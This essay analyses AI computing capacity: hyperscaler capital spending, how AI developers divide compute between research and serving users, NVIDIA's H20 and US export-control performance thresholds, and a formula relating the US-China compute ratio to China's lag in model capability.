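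Not all of this money buys chips. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA received 26.8 cents of each dollar the five largest cloud companies spent in the June quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

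Google's 65% and Tully's 80% can both be right, because companies pay for a data centre's building before its equipment. Suppose the building costs $20 and the equipment, bought a year later, costs $80. A company that doubles its construction every year will spend $80 on equipment for this year's data centre and $40 on the building for next year's, which is twice as large. Equipment is then two-thirds of its spending that year, even though it is 80% of the cost of each data centre. Google's capital spending has slightly more than doubled in the past year. A falling share of spending on chips may therefore mean that companies will soon buy more of them, which could partly explain the fall in NVIDIA's share. Cloud companies could also be buying more chips from other suppliers or designing their own.

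Changing prices make the dollar figures harder to interpret. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing this year, three times as much as in 2025. Chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and at that rate three times the money would buy 3.9 times the computing. But the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year, according to Epoch AI, because demand is so strong. If OpenAI paid that full increase for the same kinds of chip, it would get only 2.3 times as much computing. Long contracts protect it from some of the rise, so the actual increase in computing is probably closer to 3.9 times.

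Capital spending also attributes computing to the company that buys the hardware, even when another company uses it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. Ranking AI developers by capital spending would therefore greatly understate Anthropic's use of computing.

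Contracts are a better guide to the next few years. Anthropic has signed agreements for $630 billion of computing and can't cancel 70% of it. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. These commitments don't guarantee delivery (Microsoft cut this year's spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late), but they make a sudden drop in supply next year unlikely.

The same accounts may also be a sign that spending will be harder to increase in later years. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Fitzgerald still thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. A calculation by Epoch AI points to a limit on growth in computing power that a trend in benchmark scores would not reveal. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power every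 year while the world's total triples, their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% in five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, which no economy could sustain for long without growing much faster.

### How companies divide their computing

All these figures measure capacity. Developers split it between training their final models, experiments and other research, and serving users, and the split varies a great deal. Epoch AI has collected the best available figures for several companies' spending, though the periods differ and some numbers come from press reports:

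| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $7 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax (China), January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai (China), January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

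Only a small part of the research budget goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs in 2024, a tenth of its spending on research computing and about 7% of its total computing spending. The rest of the research money went to experiments, generating training data and other work. OpenAI could therefore have made its final training runs several times larger without renting more chips, or made them smaller while renting more.

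OpenAI's research and training budget nearly doubled in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, even though GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecast based on chip counts would have wrongly predicted an increase in training compute for GPT-5.

Counting AI chips resembles the mistake of watching the TOP500, where forecasters counted machines without asking what they were used for. The mistake is milder here because the chips are doing AI work. Experiments lead to better algorithms, and serving users brings in money for more chips. A company's total computing power is a poor guide to its next model, but it may be a better sign of how the company will do over several years than the size of its latest training run.

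### The H20 and the limits of a limit

US export controls on AI chips use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second without sparsity, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8 bits and about 989 trillion in 16 bits. Either way the product is about 15,800, the figure in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The B200 comes to 36,000 in 16, 8 or 4 bits. With this measure, advertising a chip's speed in a shorter format no longer makes it look faster.

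Under the October 2023 rules, chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. The rules also use performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so it is harder to avoid the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of a large one. A lower tier of restrictions starts at a score of 2,400 for chips with the performance density of NVIDIA's H20.

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its score of 2,368 is just under the limit, which is good evidence that the measure had become a target. The chip does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed, so it is a poor choice for training a large model. But it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with the H100's 3,350. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, an H20 could therefore generate 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48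 on an H100.

A million H20s would count as 150,000 H100 equivalents, but they could do the work of nearly 1.2 million H100s when generating text for a few users at a time. Reasoning models generate a lot of text, both in use and during reinforcement learning, so leaving out memory speed mattered more after the rules came out than before.

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory speed. In July the government said it would grant the licences. The score helps predict which chips a company can design for China under the current rules, but those rules can change within months.

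### China as a test case

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, found about five times as much AI computing power in the United States as in China. Yet Chinese models are only some months behind, a smaller gap than one might expect if chip counts predicted capability in a simple way. In May, Epoch AI described open models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

A fivefold gap is smaller than it sounds, for the same reason that a tenfold error in the brain's speed cost the early forecasters only a few years. Effective training compute has been growing about 10.8-fold a year. If Chinese developers had the same algorithms and used the same share of their chips for training, they would reach any given level when the American total had grown another fivefold:

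lag in years = log(5) ÷ log(10.8) = 0.68

That is about eight months, which fits the actual gap fairly well.

The numbers fit less well for individual companies. At yearly rates, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on research and training in 2025, and 22 times as much as MiniMax, for which the same formula gives lags of 12 and 16 months. Z.ai and MiniMax may not be typical of China, where firms such as Alibaba have much more money. But it is also cheaper to follow, because a company that can see which methods worked doesn't have to pay for all the experiments that failed, and it can train on a stronger model's answers.

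Supporters of export controls argue that the gap in chips will have its effect later, because chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls stay useful for years. Chinese developers also have far less capacity for serving users. At yearly rates, Anthropic spent about 50 times as much as MiniMax on this capacity in 2025 and 150 times as much as Z.ai, and the revenue from those users helps to pay for more computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

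This argument is reasonable, but under the formula it requires the ratio between the two totals to grow. If the ratio stays at five to one, the lag stays at eight months however large both totals become, while a ratio of twenty to one should lengthen it to about 15 months. The lag could also grow at a constant ratio if copying became harder, for instance if American companies kept their best models to themselves, or if progress came to depend more on running large numbers of AI researchers than on training. Anyone who holds this view can publish a forecast of both the ratio and the lag now and check it in two years.
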